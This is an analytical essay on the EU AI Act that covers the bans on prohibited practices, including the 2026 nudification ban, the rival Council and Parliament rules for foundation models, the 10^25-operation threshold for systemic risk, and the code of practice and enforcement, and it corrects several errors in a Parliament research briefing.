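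The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices help distinguish real-time from ex-post identification. The Act treats identification as real-time if it happens without significant delay. Under the guidelines, a delay is generally significant once the person is likely to have left the place. Searching footage from two days ago is therefore clearly ex-post, but searching pictures from a minute ago may not be. The guidelines also narrow some other bans. Software that infers emotions from written text is outside the ban on emotion recognition because it uses no biometric data. Forecasts of where crime will happen are in principle outside the ban on predictive policing, although Parliament had wanted to cover location. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may read the bans differently.

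The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the penalties since August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, somewhat more than the Commission proposed.

In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added two bans to the AI Act and left those on biometrics unchanged. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and those that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The main targets are "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

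A provider breaks these bans by selling a system made to produce such material. It also breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from its general image generator without significant technical changes, and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A user breaks them only by setting out to make the material. The older bans mostly concern what an authority, employer or company does to people with a system, while these two also make the developer of a general tool responsible for what its users can do with it.

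## Foundation models and general-purpose AI

The AI Act classifies most systems by their provider's intended purpose. This works for a program that ranks job applicants, but not for a large language model, which can rank applicants, draft contracts or write poems, and whose developer may have intended none of these uses. The Commission proposal had no rules for such models. A developer could release one with no stated purpose and have very few obligations, while a small company that built a high-risk product on it would have to vouch for training data it had never seen.

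According to Madiega, the European Enterprises Alliance complained that companies offering general-purpose interfaces or open-source models could not tell what obligations they would have if customers put these products to high-risk uses.

To fill the gap, the Council wrote rules for general-purpose AI systems, while Parliament wrote most of its rules for foundation models, a term that Stanford researchers had coined in 2021. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product that a company builds around it, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters.

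### The Council's postponed rules

The Council of the European Union defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. A system that could be used as a high-risk system, or as part of one, would have to meet a version of the high-risk requirements. The Commission would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to set out that version in implementing acts. These are binding rules that the Commission adopts, under the control of a committee of national officials, to put a law into effect.

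In the cover note to ministers, the two reasons for waiting are that the Commission could first consult, assess the impact in detail and find out what was technically feasible, and that the member states would "keep the final say". Their ambassadors settled the text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the caution seemed more reasonable then than it did by the following summer. The drawback of waiting was that developers would not know their duties for up to a year and a half after the law took effect.

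A provider would be exempt from these duties if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, provided it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. It would still have to act against any misuse it learned of. The developer of a popular chatbot nearly always has reason to expect some misuse, so depending on how strictly authorities applied that condition, the exemption could have been worthless or could have left the duties with no real effect.

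Madiega describes the Council's position on general-purpose AI in two bullets, about thirty words in total. He writes in the first that the Council would impose requirements through implementing acts, and in the next that it added "new provisions" on general-purpose AI. Both describe the same new part of the law, so a reader may mistake one change for two. Neither mentions that the requirements were those for high-risk systems, or that a provider could opt out.

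### Parliament's three layers

Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Before releasing one, its provider would have to:

- identify and reduce any foreseeable threat from the model to people's safety, health or basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
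- use only datasets under suitable controls, including checks for bias;
- design and test the model for performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can understand its workings), corrigibility (how readily they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity;
- make its energy use measurable, and reduce it once EU standards existed;
- write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
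- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

The second layer covered generative models, whose providers would also have to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The third layer concerned downstream companies. If a company built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, the model's provider would have to give it information, technical access and other help. Unfair contract terms imposed by a larger supplier would not bind start-ups or other small companies.

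Parliament's main reason was that downstream companies cannot control how someone else develops a model, even though a flaw in the model can pass into every product they build with it. In the plenary note, Madiega mentions more specific worries about privacy, intellectual property and disinformation. The best objection to Parliament's list is that much of it was vague. Developers had no agreed way to measure interpretability or corrigibility in 2023, so Parliament too was leaving much to be decided later, by standards bodies instead of the Commission. Parliament also imposed the same duties on a university spin-off as on Google.

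The briefing covers all this in a paragraph of about 160 words, and the outline is right. But it wrongly describes generative models as using language models to make "art, music and other content". Parliament's definition did not depend on language models, and many image generators work differently. More seriously, Madiega writes two paragraphs later that open-source components would be "largely exempted". Parliament's duties expressly covered foundation models under open-source licences, so an open-source developer relying on the briefing could have wrongly concluded that those duties would not apply to their model.

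### The box on the latest debates

In the June 2023 edition's box "Policy debate latest issues", the names of critics and campaigners appear only in the hyperlinks, which a printed copy loses. The first link is to Madiega's own note on general-purpose AI, which adds liability and accountability to the list of worries.

The box links to a post on a specialist law blog about copyright and to an academic proposal for separate audits of developers, their models and the products built on them. The warning that strict duties could deter investment links to a paper by Philipp Hacker and two co-authors, who wanted the law to focus on concrete high-risk uses rather than the model itself. The box cites DigitalEurope, an industry association, on sandboxes and the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, on open-source AI.

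The box also devotes one sentence to the most alarming predictions, mentioning concerns about "societal-scale risks similar to nuclear weapons" and linking to a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research group, on the risk of human extinction. Madiega does not use the word "extinction". For the calls to pause AI development, the box links to the campaign group PauseAI and to a Reuters report on an open letter whose signatories, including Elon Musk, wanted to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed a pause. The warning about investment was much more relevant to the coming negotiations because it concerned duties to assess and reduce risks, which Parliament wanted to impose on every provider of a foundation model.

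### How developers scored in 2023

One of the links leads to *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which scored ten developers and their main models against Parliament's rules the day after Parliament's vote. The Stanford researchers found 22 requirements in Parliament's text and chose the 12 they could judge from public information. They gave each developer 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored separately and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the whole team settled the differences.

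Hugging Face's open model BLOOM came first with 36 points, according to the newsletter Tech Brew (2023). Google's PaLM 2 had 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 had 25 and Meta's LLaMA had 21. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below a quarter of the maximum. Most developers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. No developer explained which risks it had failed to mitigate and why, which Parliament's text would have required. Klyman told Axios, in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), that as a result "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

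Open and closed developers fell short on different requirements. EleutherAI, which published its models openly, scored 19 out of 20 for disclosing data and computing resources, while PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12 on deployment. A company can control deployment more easily if it doesn't release the model. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that a developer matching the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on every requirement would score 42, and concluded that compliance was feasible. Their conclusion is persuasive for disclosure, since a closed developer could choose to publish more, but less so for deployment, because a developer that has released its model openly cannot easily monitor what others do with it.

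The scores measured what companies made public, so a low score could reflect secrecy as much as bad practice. They left out some of the most demanding requirements, which outsiders could not check, and the researchers warned that full compliance would be harder than the results suggested. A low score did not mean that a company was breaking the law, because Parliament's text was only a negotiating position. The results date from mid-2023, and the rules used for scoring never took effect in that form.

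### A language model in a hiring assistant

Suppose one company, the developer, trains a large language model. Another, the builder, uses it to make an assistant that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

Under the Council's text, the builder is the provider of a new high-risk system and must meet all the obligations of such providers. The developer must meet the adapted high-risk requirements once the implementing acts apply, assess its own compliance, and give the builder the information it needs. The developer has none of these obligations if it has validly excluded all high-risk uses, but excluding only recruitment would not be enough.

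Under Parliament's text, by contrast, the developer must, regardless of its terms of use, meet all the duties for foundation models, and the extra ones if the model serves a generative system. The law firm Sidley pointed out in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that these duties do not apply to companies that merely use a foundation model, though the high-risk rules may. The builder is therefore responsible for the hiring assistant, and can demand documentation and help from the developer.

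The final Act also divides duties between the model's developer and the builder of a high-risk system based on it, but requires less of most developers. They must document the model, inform the builder about its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Only developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce their models' wider risks. The builder has the full duties of a high-risk provider. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a builder that retrains the model generally becomes a model provider itself only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

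### The dispute of late 2023

By autumn 2023 the negotiators were discussing stricter rules for only the most capable models. On 7 November Spain, then holding the Council's rotating presidency, proposed giving the Commission sole power to investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). "High-impact" models would also face adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

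France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules for models. They wanted the law to regulate uses, while developers committed themselves to codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. France and Germany hoped their own developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American companies. The three governments' proposal was weaker than the Council's 2022 position, which would have made some requirements binding. Parliament's negotiators refused because self-regulation would have left companies that used the models dependent on whatever developers chose to tell them.

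The December deal kept binding rules but put most of the burden on the providers of a few models. All providers of general-purpose AI models have the four basic duties in the hiring example. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

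The final Act keeps Parliament's requirement that model providers give information to downstream companies, and it expands Parliament's proposed summary of copyrighted training material to cover all training content. It omits Parliament's proposals for a general duty to reduce risks, registration of every model and specific safeguards against illegal content. The Commission can still use implementing acts, as the Council proposed, as a fallback if a code of practice proves inadequate.

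### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Parliament had already defined "large training runs" as those needing resources "above a very high threshold", but gave no number. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or reach are equivalent.

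In both 2024 editions, Madiega wrongly explains the Act's unit of computation as floating-point operations "per second", and adds in an endnote that it measures a computer's processing speed. The Act counts the total number of operations, however long they take. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, since FLOPs can mean operations and FLOPS usually means operations per second.

On Madiega's erroneous reading, the threshold of 10^25 operations per second would apply to nobody. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10^18 a second, so they would reach a total of 10^25 in about 29 days. Doing 10^25 operations every second would take 25 billion such chips.

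Training most language models takes roughly six operations per parameter (a value the model learns) for each token (a piece of text) they train on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

Madiega reports Hacker's view that the computation threshold is too high, but not the reasons for it. One argument for that view is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. On the other hand, training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Computation is at best a rough proxy for risk, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The Commission can adjust the threshold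 as the technology changes.

### The code of practice and enforcement

The Act describes the duties of model providers only briefly, so a code of practice sets out how to meet them. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and demands it thought went beyond the Act.

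The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes or have the model withdrawn, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office does this work as part of the Commission, rather than as the separate body Parliament wanted.

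In the hiring example, the Commission supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the builder. The developer of a new model must already give the builder information about it, but the builder's duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.
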